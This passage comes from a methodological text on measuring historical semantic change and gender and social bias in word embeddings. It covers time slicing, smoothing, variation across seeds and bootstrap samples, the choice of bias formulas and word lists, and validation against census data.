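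Replacing a few traits can sharply change an average of ten ratings. Replacing a trait rated 2 with one rated −2 lowers the average by 0.4, so the fall in the 1970s would take about six such replacements. All ten traits changed between the 1960s and the 1970s. But eight of the ten also differ between the 1960s and the 1980s, although the average was positive in both decades. Turnover in these lists is therefore weak evidence of upheaval, and the average's change of sign is stronger evidence.

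The negative traits may not describe women. Three of the traits from the 1970s, which Ma and colleagues translate as *filial*, *loyal* and *mediocre*, are Confucian terms. The *People's Daily* took part in a national campaign against Confucius in 1974, and articles that condemned the old treatment of women could have brought these words, and words like *evil*, closer to *woman* without insulting women. Reading a sample of the passages would help settle this.

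For the annual models, Ma and colleagues correlated each group's trait associations in one year with its associations in every other year. The correlations were above 0.8 between consecutive years and between 0.4 and 0.6 across several decades. The years of the Cultural Revolution, 1966 to 1976, had a band of correlations below 0.4.

They also compared the five years before an event with the five years after it. Their WEAT score is a group's average cosine similarity with pleasant words minus its average with unpleasant ones, without the usual standardisation. They then divided the change in this score by its standard deviation to get Cohen's d.

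| Event | Group | Cohen's d | t | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural Revolution | Poor | 0.68 | 2.77 | 67 |
| Cultural Revolution | Women | −0.74 | −4.37 | 142 |
| Cultural Revolution | Young | −0.67 | −2.35 | 49 |
| Economic reform | Rich | 0.82 | 3.51 | 74 |

### Do the annual models add anything?

The Cultural Revolution covers four years of the 1960s slice and seven years of the 1970s slice. If the words around women had changed as soon as it began, the 1960s average should have fallen. As a rough guide, six years at 1.70 and four at −0.57 would give 0.79, but the actual average was slightly higher than in the 1950s. This suggests that the change came after 1969. The before-and-after test suggests that it came earlier, since Ma and colleagues describe the Cultural Revolution's effects as immediate.

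Both results can be right because they come from different measures. The decade score covers the ten traits that most distinguish women from men, while the WEAT score compares women with fixed lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. If the newspaper used harsher language about everyone after 1966, women's WEAT score would fall, but the traits that separated women from men could stay the same.

The correlations also differ from the decade scores for the Cultural Revolution. Women's trait associations were relatively stable even though their decade score reversed, while ethnic minorities' trait associations were clearly disrupted but their decade score hardly moved. Both results are possible because a correlation over hundreds of traits can stay fairly high while the top ten change, and the traits can be thoroughly reordered while the top ten stay pleasant.

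The difference between the decade and annual results therefore can't be attributed to the length of the slices. To isolate the effect of length, Ma and colleagues could compute the same score, such as WEAT, from both sets of models. They could also move the slice boundaries. A slice from 1966 to 1976 would contain the whole Cultural Revolution, and decades starting in 1955 would show whether the reversal for women depends on where the decades begin.

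Low correlations between years can also come from noisier vectors. The paper reports no repeated training with different seeds and no shuffled control, so the amount of noise in each year is unknown. If the errors in two years are independent, the observed correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two years' scores, meaning the correlation between two independent measurements of the same year. If the true correlation and both reliabilities are 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.81, similar to that of ordinary neighbouring years. If both reliabilities fell to 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.36 with no change in the true correlation. Reliability could fall this far if words like *charming* and *elegant* nearly disappeared from the newspaper for a decade, even if the total amount of text stayed the same.

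Another problem is that the before-and-after test for women has 142 degrees of freedom, whereas ten annual scores would give 8. Ma and colleagues probably counted each word for women in each year as a separate observation, which would mean about 14 words a year. Words from the same year share a model and that year's news, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. If those scores have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 2.2 times as large and t falls from 4.4 to about 2.0, below the 2.3 needed for significance with only ten years. Comparing each word with itself before and after the event would recover some of the lost precision.

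Neighbouring years may not be independent either, since a three-year campaign puts the same slogans into three annual slices. Still, the newspaper's language was unusual during the Cultural Revolution by three measures, which is reasonable evidence of a real change. The size of the change, its exact timing and which groups it affected most are much less certain.

### A small corpus with a known answer

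Few historical corpora are as large as the *People's Daily*, which has 10 million words a year. Rodman's *A Timely Intervention* tested four ways of handling time on a corpus of 206,190 words. The corpus consisted of the headlines, abstracts and first paragraphs of 3,105 newspaper articles from 1855 to 2016 that had *equality* in the headline. Even though each slice covered 25 years, the earliest contained only 80 articles, or about 5,000 words.

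To create a benchmark for the models, Rodman first had two students code 400 articles according to whose equality was at issue, such as women's or Germany's. They agreed on 89 per cent of the articles. A program trained on their codes then estimated each topic's share of the articles in every period except the earliest, for which Rodman relied on manual coding.

Rodman chose five topics that could each be represented by a single word, and merged synonyms so that, for example, *Negro*, *colored* and *African American* counted as one word throughout. If a model works, the cosine similarity between *equality* and *gender* should rise and fall with the share of articles about gender.

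| Method | Treatment of time | Correlation with the coded topics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slices | A separate model for each period | 0.554 |
| Overlapping slices | Each period borrows the nearest 10% of articles from its neighbours | 0.563 |
| Chronological training | Each model starts from the previous period's vectors | 0.611 |
| Alignment | Separate models, rotated to match | 0.514 |

Chronological training came closest, but the correlations are based on only 35 points (five topics in seven periods). Even if those points were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.611 would run from about 0.35 to 0.79. The aligned slices give a better idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Rotation doesn't change cosines within a period, so these slices should have scored the same as the independent ones, but they scored 0.04 lower, presumably because the models used different random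 samples of the articles. Chronological training beat the independent slices by only 0.06, which is not much larger than that difference.

The winning method also used more text. Its first model started from vectors trained on the whole corpus, so articles from 2016 could affect the vectors for 1855. Compared with the coded topics, its earliest slice overstated the link between equality and gender and understated the link between equality and African Americans. Later meanings may have remained in that slice because 80 short articles were too few to correct the starting vectors.

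For small corpora, Rodman recommends making slices as short as the text allows, with at least 100 to 500 documents in each. A single day, such as September 11, 2001, can change how people use a word, and the results then depend on whether the boundary between slices falls before or after that day.

### Dating a change

Rodman also used the best-performing model to track the words *social* and *equality*. Their vectors were close after the Civil War, when "social equality" was a euphemism that expressed white fears of racial mixing. They drifted apart before the civil rights era and have moved closer again in recent decades. Rodman read the recent articles and found that the phrase had expanded to cover economic relationships. Comparing only the first and last periods would have missed the drop in similarity between them, and someone looking only at the cosines could have concluded that the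 old meaning had returned.

In tests on tweets, Shoemark and colleagues also found that using the whole time series worked better than comparing only its endpoints. Over long periods, models trained separately and then aligned did better than models that each started from the previous one. This seems to contradict Rodman, but the tasks differ. Rodman compared two words within each period, in a corpus so small that extra text was valuable. Shoemark and colleagues measured each word's distance from its own vector at another time, where errors passed from one model to the next may build up.

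They also found that the results depend on the reference slice. Distances from the first slice show how far a word has moved in total, while distances from the previous slice show how fast it is moving. If a word changes for two years and then changes back, its distances from the first slice form a plateau, and its distances from the previous slice form two peaks. Slow drift is easy to see in distances from the first slice but can be hidden by noise in distances from the previous one. However, any noise in the first slice affects every later distance measured from it.

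Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, developed a test that gives each change a date. They applied it to Google Books in five-year slices, Amazon film reviews by year and tweets by month. The test takes a word's distance from its first vector in each slice and standardises it against the distances of all other words in that slice. For every possible date j, it then computes

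K(j) = mean score after slice j − mean score up to slice j

The program shuffles the order of the scores about 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled series gives a larger K at the same date. It picks the date with the smallest p-value among slices where the word's score is at least 1.75 standard deviations above the average. Picking the smallest p-value from many dates makes false alarms more common than that p-value implies.

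In Google Books, the test dates the change in *tape* to 1970, although the word's vectors had begun to move in the 1950s, when magnetic tape recorders came into use. The delay arises because the test assumes that a word's score stays at one level, jumps, and then stays at another. If the score rises by the same amount b in each of n slices, K(j) equals bn/2 for every date j, so the size of K doesn't indicate when the change happened. The shuffled values of K vary least in the middle of the series, which tends to give the smallest p-value there. The requirement of 1.75 standard deviations can then push the date later, because a rising score reaches that level only towards the end.

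Short slices don't guarantee exact dates. In the tweets, the test places the new sense of *sandy* in September 2012, but Hurricane Sandy did not form until late October. This may be because the test reports the last slice before the jump.

Kulkarni and colleagues also assume that the errors in different slices are independent. If the errors in neighbouring slices have a correlation of 0.5, and this correlation halves with each further slice between them, then 21 slices give about as much information on an average as 7 independent ones. The test's p-values would then be too small.

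The test is poorly suited to short reversals because it is designed to detect a lasting change of level. If a 20-year series stays at 0.10 except for a two-year drop to −0.10 in the middle, the means before and after any date differ by at most about 0.04. For an event like the Cultural Revolution, a researcher would do better to compare those years directly with the years before and after.

More text helps, but even very large annual slices miss many changes. Tsakalidis and colleagues measured how far each word's vector in their annual SGNS models of British websites had moved from its vector for 2000. The timing of some shifts matches outside events well. *Tweet* moved faster after Twitter's launch in 2006, and *tablet* moved most in 2010, when Apple released the iPad.

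Tsakalidis and colleagues then checked the vectors against 65 words that, according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, gained a new meaning between 2001 and 2013. A random ranking would place 10 per cent of the 65 in the top tenth of about 47,800 words. The actual share was 17 per cent when they compared 2000 with 2001, before most of the words had time to change. It rose to 35 per cent for 2005 but was only 32 per cent for 2013. One of the hardest words to detect was *like*, probably because its new use on social media is a small share of all its uses.

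### Sharing text between periods

Several methods reduce the noise in short slices by borrowing information from other periods. Each has to assume something about how language changes.

Using overlapping slices assumes that texts near a border belong to both sides. A common method is to move a ten-year slice forward one year at a time, so that neighbouring slices share nine-tenths of their text. The resulting curve is smooth whether or not the language changed smoothly. In the earlier example, the two-year reversal would affect eleven slices, with a score of 0.06 in nine of them and 0.08 in the other two. Agreement between neighbouring slices is also not evidence of reliability, because they contain mostly the same text.

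Starting each model from the last means assuming that a word begins a period with the meaning it had at the end of the previous one. A word that never occurs in a period keeps its old vector and appears perfectly stable. Tsakalidis and colleagues' second set of vectors carries over even more from earlier years. Each word's vector is the sum of fixed random vectors assigned to its context words, and each year's sum starts from the previous year's total. If a word has one set of contexts for ten years and an entirely different set in the eleventh, with the same amount of text each year, the new contexts make up one-eleventh of the total. The cosine distance between the tenth and eleventh years is then 0.005, whereas with independent slices it would be 1. This carryover may partly explain why these vectors did no better than chance on the 65 dictionary words.

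Another approach gives each word a base vector for the whole corpus plus an offset for each period. *Abolitionist Networks* (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021) used this for American newspapers from 1827 to 1865, in which the meaning of *cabinet* shifted from a small room to a group of politicians. Training penalises the squared size of the offsets, which keeps them near zero unless the text gives strong evidence of a difference.

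This penalty doesn't depend on the order of the periods, so it does not favour gradual change over abrupt change. It pulls every period towards the word's overall average, most strongly when there is little text. In a simple version, an offset based on n occurrences might keep n/(n + 100) of its size, which is 90 per cent for 900 occurrences and 20 per cent for 25. Rare words then appear to change less than they really do, whereas in independent slices they appear to change more.

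Soni and colleagues wanted to know which newspapers adopted new meanings first. They added a further offset for each newspaper in each period, which helps to separate a change in the language from a change in the mix of newspapers. As a control, they randomly swapped words between newspapers 100 times and kept a result only if it exceeded 95 per cent of those from the swapped text. Two newspapers edited by women, the *Provincial Freeman* and the *Lily*, led many of the changes that passed. The control tests which newspaper was ahead, but not whether the word's meaning changed between periods.

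### Smoothing over time

Dynamic embeddings assume that vectors move gradually. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Word Embeddings for Evolving Semantic Discovery*, trained 27 annual slices of the *New York Times* together by minimising

½ Σ ‖Y(t) − U(t)U(t)ᵀ‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖U(t)‖² + (τ/2) Σ ‖U(t) − U(t−1)‖²

Y(t) is the PPMI table for year t, and U(t) holds that year's word vectors. The first term fits the vectors to the year's text, the second keeps them short, and the third, weighted by τ, penalises changes in the vectors from one year to the next. When τ is 0, each year is fitted independently, and as τ grows without limit, each word ends up with one vector for the whole period. The third term also keeps the vectors for different years in the same orientation, so they need no separate alignment.

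Because the penalty squares each step, it is smaller when a change is spread over several years. A movement of 1 in a single year adds a penalty of 1, but five steps of 0.2 add only 5 × 0.04, or 0.2. The table shows the result of applying the same kind of penalty directly to the earlier bias score, which is 0.10 except during the two-year reversal. The weight s is the strength of the smoothing relative to the evidence from each year, so having less text in a year has the same effect as a larger s.

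| Year | Actual score | Smoothed, s = 1 | Smoothed, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| One year before | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First year of reversal | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Second year of reversal | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| One year after | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two years after | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With weak smoothing, the score barely turns negative, and with strong smoothing it stays positive. In both cases the decline seems to begin before the event that caused it. A historian could infer from this that attitudes were already changing.

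Yao and colleagues tested how well smoothing fills in a missing year. They had each model match names across time, such as *obama* in 2012 with *bush* in 2002, and scored each match as 1 divided by the correct name's rank. They then deleted 99.9 per cent of the co-occurrences in every third year. The average score fell from 0.158 to 0.036 for separately trained and aligned models, but rose slightly for the jointly trained model, from 0.422 to 0.443.

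Yao and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for lasting changes, but it also means that the model can score well on the test with almost no text from a third of the years. One of those years was 1994, when *apple* briefly moved from fruit towards technology because of news about the company. With 99.9 per cent of that year's co-occurrences removed, the model would probably have placed *apple* among the fruit, as in the neighbouring years, and the test score would hardly have changed.

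The test also favors stable embeddings. A single static model of the whole period, which cannot represent change, scored 0.356, more than twice the score of the aligned annual models. On a second test, which matched new technologies with what they replaced, the static model scored 0.047, the aligned models 0.050 and the joint model 0.144. Joint training therefore seems to help capture lasting change across long gaps.

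Bamler and Mandt (2017), in *Dynamic Word Embeddings*, express the same assumption as a probability. Each vector takes a random, normally distributed step between time points, so large jumps are very unlikely. *Empirical Study of Diachronic Word Embeddings for Scarce Data* (2019) describes a version that updates the vectors one period at a time, using only text up to that point. An abrupt change can appear late in this version but not before it happened, so it is safer than smoothing in both directions for dating the start of a change.

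Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart developed embedding regression, which does not require training a separate model for each period. It builds a vector for every occurrence of a word by averaging pre-trained vectors of the surrounding words and applying a correction that reduces the influence of very common ones. A regression then estimates how these vectors vary with the date, the newspaper or the type of article. The method assumes that the surrounding words kept the same meanings throughout, which is doubtful over a century.

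The researcher also has to choose how to represent time in the regression. A linear trend spreads an abrupt change over the whole period. A separate coefficient for each year avoids this smoothing, but the estimates are noisy for rare words. For the *People's Daily*, a single coefficient for 1966–1976 would test for a shift during the Cultural Revolution without splitting it between two decades.

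## Repeated training, resampled documents and alternative word lists

A drop in one annual bias score may be due to chance, and the best way to find out is to repeat the measurement. Researchers can retrain the model with another random seed or another sample of documents, or recompute the score with other reasonable words or another formula. A drop that persists under one of these changes can disappear under the others.

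### Random seeds

In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) trained three SGNS models with identical settings on the same Google Books text. They then measured the share of words for which all three models had the same nearest neighbour.

| Text | 1 pass over the text | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
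| German, 1900–1904 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

More training passes made the results much more repeatable, but even the best models gave different nearest neighbours for 43 per cent of words. The early English slice had about a thirtieth as much text as the late one, and its results were less repeatable. *Romantic* was among the most frequent 6 per cent of words in 1900–1904, yet its nearest neighbour was *fanciful* in one model, *melancholies* in another and *lazzaroni* (the poor of Naples) in the third. The three models matched human similarity ratings almost equally well, so a good benchmark score does not rule out this problem.

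Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured stability as the number of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two models share. In three word2vec models trained on about 690,000 words of *New York Times* arts coverage, any two of the lists for *international* shared four words on average, and only *metropolitan* and *national* appeared in all three. *International* occurs 106 times in that corpus, far above the usual frequency thresholds. GloVe and SVD of PPMI were more stable than word2vec.

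Wendlandt and colleagues also report that frequency is not a major factor in stability, because leaving it out of their regression hardly changed the fit. But the regression also compared models from different corpora and algorithms, and those differences could easily hide the effect of frequency. Within a single corpus, they found that rare words were less stable.

Neighbour lists are a strict test of stability, but bias scores, which average over many cosines, also vary between training runs. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues trained ten GloVe models on 976 million words of the *New York Times*, changing only the random seed. The WEAT effect size for the association of science and arts words with male and female words averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If two decades had the same true score and this much variation, the scores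 from one model of each would differ by more than 0.34 about 5 per cent of the time. If each score were averaged over ten models, that threshold would fall to 0.11.

Fixing the seed hides this variation without reducing the error. If ten seeds give *nurse* scores between 0.02 and 0.12, a researcher who always uses the seed that gives 0.12 will get 0.12 every time. Hellrich and Hahn call this "faux reliability", because it replaces a random distortion with a fixed one. Using the same seed to train models on text from two different decades doesn't cancel the error either, because the program applies the random numbers to different text. A fixed seed helps other researchers check the code, though many programs also need to run on a single processor thread to give identical results.

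### Resampled documents

Even when a method has no random steps, as with weighted SVD, its results depend on which documents are in the corpus. A bootstrap estimates how much. The researcher draws N documents at random with replacement from a corpus of N, so some documents appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all, then trains a new model on the sample and repeats the process many times.

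Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, did this with six fairly small corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | Words per document | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* sports, 2000 | 8,786 | 708 | 6.2 million |
| *New York Times* music, 2000 | 3,666 | 715 | 2.6 million |
| Reddit, AskScience | 331,635 | 44 | 14.6 million |
| Reddit, AskHistorians | 63,578 | 66 | 4.2 million |
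| US appeals court, 4th Circuit | 5,368 | 2,281 | 12.2 million |
| US appeals court, 9th Circuit | 9,729 | 2,108 | 20.5 million |

They used SGNS, GloVe, SVD of PPMI, and latent semantic analysis, which builds vectors from a table of words and documents. For each algorithm and corpus, they trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in random order and 50 on bootstrap samples, for a total of 3,600 models. They then compared the cosines between 20 query words and the rest of the vocabulary.

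Changing the order of the documents added little variation. Resampling them increased variation for every algorithm, though only slightly for PPMI. PPMI was already the most variable, probably because this version of it randomly dropped frequent words.

Antoniak and Mimno list the ten nearest neighbours of *pregnancy* in SGNS models trained on seven bootstrap samples of the 9th Circuit corpus, and no word appears in all seven lists. One list includes *viability*, *abortion* and *fetus*, so a reader might conclude that the judges associated pregnancy with abortion law. Another includes *incarceration*, *visit* and *birthday*, which might suggest an association with prisons instead. This corpus has twice as much text as a year of the *People's Daily*, so a model trained on a single year of that newspaper could be just as misleading for some words.

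Scores varied more when the corpus was smaller and when Antoniak and Mimno resampled whole documents instead of sentences. Resampling documents adds variation because some words are concentrated in a few documents. Suppose a defendant's name occurs 40 times in one court opinion and nowhere else. When whole opinions are resampled, the name is absent from 37 per cent of samples and occurs 40, 80 or more times in the others, so its count has a standard deviation of about 40. If each mention is in a separate sentence, resampling sentences reduces that standard deviation to about 6. Resampling sentences therefore makes the name's vector look much more reliable than it is.

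Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosines over bootstrap samples, and found about 20 samples sufficient. The average is more repeatable than the result from a single model, so two researchers with the same corpus would get nearly the same value. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty about the documents, though, and a new set of opinions from the same judges could still give a rather different average. The spread across bootstrap samples estimates the size of that difference, so a study should report it along with the average.

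Hellrich and Hahn, by contrast, advise against training on samples because they found very low agreement between models trained on different samples. Their advice makes sense for describing one fixed collection as precisely as possible. But a historian who wants to draw conclusions about the people who wrote the texts needs to know how much the result depends on the particular documents, and low agreement between samples suggests that it may depend on them heavily.

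The bootstrap can also underestimate uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* describes a rare word that many documents use in the same way. Its counts are sparse but similar in every sample, so its vector appears stable even though the model fits those counts poorly. The paper proposes standard errors for GloVe that depend more on word frequency than the bootstrap's do and take less time to compute.

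The choice of algorithm may depend on which kind of variation matters. Rettenmeier trained 16 models on bootstrap samples for each of seven languages. GloVe models differed most from one another in every language and fastText models least, although GloVe was the most stable method in Wendlandt and colleagues' tests. The two studies also measured stability differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

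### A bootstrap interval for a change over time

Suppose the bias score of *nurse* falls from 0.12 in the 1950s to 0.06 in the 1990s, a change of −0.06. To estimate the uncertainty in this change, the researcher resamples each decade's documents separately and trains a model on each sample, using a new seed each time.

Say the standard deviation of the score across samples is 0.030 in the 1950s and 0.020 in the 1990s. The two decades contain different documents, so the variances add up:

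SD of the change = √( 0.030² + 0.020² ) = 0.036

The 95 per cent interval is −0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.036, or −0.131 to 0.011. It includes zero, so the data are consistent with a large fall or with no change.

If the researcher had varied only the seed, which gives a standard deviation of 0.010 in each decade, the interval would have run from −0.088 to −0.032, and the fall would have looked clear. Training ten models with different seeds on every bootstrap sample and averaging their results would narrow the full interval only slightly, to between −0.126 and 0.006, because most of the uncertainty comes from the documents. When computing time is limited, training one model on each of many samples is better than training many models on a few samples.

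With several hundred samples, the researcher can sort the changes and remove the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent instead of using the normal approximation. In either case, the resampled units should be large enough to be roughly independent of each other. If a newspaper covers one trial in 30 articles, resampling articles treats them as 30 separate pieces of evidence, so resampling whole weeks or months would be safer.

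This interval works for bias scores but not for semantic shift. Noise increases distances, so an interval for a shift will almost never include zero, and a shuffled baseline is still needed to judge the shift.

### A few influential documents

A bootstrap shows how much a score depends on the documents, but not which ones matter. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues found a way to identify them. Retraining without each of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles in turn would take too long, so they subtracted one article's co-occurrences from the GloVe table, kept the context vectors fixed, and estimated how far the vectors of the WEAT words would move. When they removed sets of articles and retrained to check the estimates, the estimated and actual changes were almost perfectly correlated (r² of at least 0.985).

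Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the association of science with men (0.07 per cent of the corpus) reversed the sign of the WEAT score. In Simple English Wikipedia, with 29,344 articles, removing ten reduced the score by 40 per cent.

Brunet and colleagues chose these articles for their influence, so the reversal doesn't mean that ordinary gaps in an archive would have the same effect. When they removed 36 sets of articles chosen at random, only two of the removals changed a score significantly, about as many as expected by chance at the 5 per cent level. The random sets from the *New York Times* contained 10,000 articles each, ten times as many as the set whose removal reversed the score.

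But documents don't enter or leave a newspaper at random. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy, because *astronomy* was one of the rarest science words on the list. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association between science and men, and an article about the barriers facing women in astronomy weakened it. If a newspaper hired an astronomy reporter in one decade, its WEAT score could change noticeably even if its treatment of women and men in science stayed the same.

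A few of the most influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only related ones, so searching for the listed words would miss them. Articles that influence the score in one algorithm also influence it in another. After Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, the word2vec score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. In a historical study, researchers could identify and read the most influential articles from each decade to see whether a trend depends on a small group of similar texts.

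### Gender bias across 32 seeds

The most thorough study of the reliability of bias scores is *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, by Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021). They used three corpora, the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians and a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103. On each corpus they trained 32 SGNS and 32 GloVe models with different random seeds. All 192 models had 300 dimensions. They used 23 gender pairs, such as *father* and *mother*, to score words including occupations, adjectives, 10,000 frequent English words and the whole vocabulary of each corpus.

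To measure agreement between seeds, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For one word, such as *nurse*, they made a table with a row for each gender pair and a column for each seed. In terms of variances, the coefficient is

ICC = between pairs / ( between pairs + between seeds + remaining error )

An ICC of 1 means that changing the seed has no effect. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent. Most words scored above 0.6 with every formula. In SGNS models of WikiText-103, only 0.01 per cent of the frequent words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the whole vocabulary.

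These results are reassuring, but the ICC compares seed variation with differences between gender pairs, whereas a historical study has to compare it with change over time. If the scores of *nurse* have a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs and the seed adds an error of 0.03, the ICC is 0.92. If the standard deviation across pairs is only 0.03, the same error gives an ICC of 0.5. A high ICC therefore doesn't guarantee that the seed error is small compared with a change of 0.02 between two decades. All three corpora also contain more than 100 million words, far more than most annual slices, and Du and colleagues did not resample documents.

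They used Cronbach's alpha to test whether words meant to measure the same thing give similar results. For t words,

α = t/(t − 1) × ( 1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total )

If the words are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances and α is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies more and α approaches 1. Du and colleagues treat 0.7 as acceptable. The 23 gender pairs reached it, as did most of their six eight-word lists on subjects such as family and science.

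Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long list can reach the 0.7 threshold even when its items agree only weakly. Eight equally variable words need an average correlation of about 0.23 to reach it, while 23 gender pairs need only about 0.09. The result for the gender pairs supports averaging over all 23, but it doesn't show that any one pair could replace another.

Consistency also depended on the corpus. The mathematics list was consistent in AskScience but often inconsistent in AskHistorians. It includes *addition* and *numbers*, which probably have little to do with mathematics in most posts about history. Similarly, a list that is consistent in recent newspapers could be inconsistent in older ones.

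### Three formulas for the same bias

Du and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a word w against a male word m and a female word f:

- difference of cosines: cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)
- relational inner product association (RIPA): w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖
- neighbourhood bias: (neighbours leaning male − neighbours leaning female) / 100, among the word's 100 nearest neighbours

The formulas can even give opposite directions of bias. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *nurse* is (0, 2), *she* is (3, 4) and *he* is (4, 3). The difference of cosines is −0.2 and RIPA is −1.41, so both show a bias towards *she*. If the vector for *he* doubles in length to (8, 6), its angle with *nurse* stays the same, so the difference of cosines is still −0.2. But m − f becomes (5, 2), and RIPA rises to 0.74, which shows a bias towards *he*.

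RIPA also changes with the length of the scored word's vector. When Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez scaled every vector in a GloVe model to length one, the RIPA score fell from 0.2274 to 0.0344. In neighbourhood bias, a neighbour with a cosine difference of 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.3, because the metric doesn't measure how strongly each neighbour leans.

Agreement between the three formulas was low for most words and most gender pairs. Du and colleagues measured it with a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences between formulas but is lowered by differences in spread. If two formulas give perfectly correlated scores but one set has five times the spread of the other, this ICC is 0.38. Standardising the scores first would remove that effect.

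The correlations between the formulas' scores were much higher, from 0.84 between RIPA and neighbourhood bias to 0.92 between RIPA and the difference of cosines. The choice of formula therefore matters less in a study that only ranks words than in one that interprets the size of each score or the sign of scores near zero.

Du and colleagues then used regression to explain why some words were more reliable than others. The algorithm accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in agreement between seeds and 43 per cent of the variance in agreement between formulas, while the corpus accounted for only 1 and 3 per cent. Properties of the words explained another 33 per cent of the variance in agreement between seeds, and frequent words were generally more reliable.

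SGNS used a window of 5 and five passes over the text, while GloVe used a window of 15 and fifteen passes. The figures for the algorithm therefore include the effect of these settings, which the study cannot separate from the effect of the algorithm itself. The percentages are also rough because they are based on only two algorithms and three corpora.

An appendix reports tests of two other settings for SGNS on AskHistorians, one with 100 dimensions instead of 300 and one with three passes instead of five. The reliability values changed but the overall pattern did not, which suggests that the main findings don't depend on those two choices, at least in that corpus. The appendix includes no tests of other context windows or of GloVe.

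### The choice of words

Changing the word list takes very little work because it needs no retraining, and it can change the conclusion. Du and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, which found that bias scores easily change in size and direction when researchers use a different gender pair or a different form of the scored word, such as its capitalised form. They also cite a 2021 paper by Antoniak and Mimno, which examined 178 gender pairs from earlier research and found that the choice of pairs can greatly affect the results.

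Suppose *nurse* scores 0.20 towards women with *she* and *he*, 0.05 with *woman* and *man*, and −0.10 with *Mary* and *John*. The average is 0.05, but without the pronouns it is −0.025, so the direction of the measured bias depends on the pronoun pair. Names are risky in historical text because *Mary* and *John* may refer mostly to biblical figures in one decade and to ordinary people in another.

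Du and colleagues found that singular pairs such as *boy* and *girl* were more reliable across seeds than plural pairs such as *boys* and *girls*, which is a reason to prefer singular pairs if they suit the question. A historian can recompute the trend with each pair left out in turn, and with random selections of pairs, much as Mirzaev and colleagues resampled their word lists. If the trend disappears without one pair, the next step is to check how the use of those two words changed.

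### What a permutation test covers

WEAT's permutation test uses a single trained model and regroups the target words into two new lists in different ways. The p-value is the share of groupings that separate the two lists at least as strongly as the original grouping. The number of possible groupings limits how small the p-value can be.

In the earlier example with four occupations, the effect size was 1.64, close to the maximum. But there are only six ways to divide four words into a first and a second list of two, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With two lists of eight words, there are 12,870 ways, so the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

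A small p-value means that the gap between the lists would be unusual if the words had been assigned to them at random. It doesn't account for variation between seeds or documents, because the vectors stay the same throughout the test. In Simple English Wikipedia, the WEAT score for instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words averaged 0.11 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the scores were normally distributed, about 30 per cent of seeds would give a negative score. Showing that the score changed between two decades requires an interval for the difference, not just a small p-value for each decade.

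The test can also give false confidence in the scores of individual words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, point out that each word's score is an average over the attribute words, but the test treats it as a single exact observation. Suppose *nurse* scores 0.05 with eight female and eight male words, and its cosines within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the score is then 0.05, as large as the score, but the permutation test ignores it. In simulations, they generated data without any bias and still obtained results like those in published studies.

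They propose a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses the individual cosines to estimate each word's bias and its uncertainty. They also add lists of neutral words and ordinary words about people as controls. When they applied the model to published embeddings, the intervals were fairly wide, and the differences between stereotyped and control words were not very large. These intervals cover variation between words but not between training runs, because each published embedding is a single trained model. A historical study would still have to retrain on resampled documents to include the uncertainty from seeds and texts.

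## Comparison with censuses, surveys and psychological tests

A bias score can stay almost the same across seeds, samples of documents and word lists and still measure the wrong thing. Reliability only sets an upper limit on how strongly the score can correlate with the quantity the researcher wants to measure. If two independent measurements of a list of occupations correlate at 0.81, neither can correlate with that quantity above 0.90 (the square root of 0.81), but the actual correlation could be anywhere below that, including zero.

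If *nurse* moves away from *she* over forty years, more men may have become nurses, writers may have stopped treating nursing as women's work, or the frequency of *she* may have changed. Retraining can't separate these explanations, but records from outside the text can help, such as a census count of the men who work as nurses or a survey of what people think of nursing.

### Women's share of occupations

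The best-known comparison uses the US census. Garg and colleagues took nine SGNS models that Hamilton and colleagues had trained on Google Books and COHA, one per decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In each decade, they scored about 70 occupations by how much closer each was to female words such as *she* and *daughter* than to male words such as *he* and *son*. They then compared each score with the percentage of workers in that occupation who were women minus the percentage who were men.

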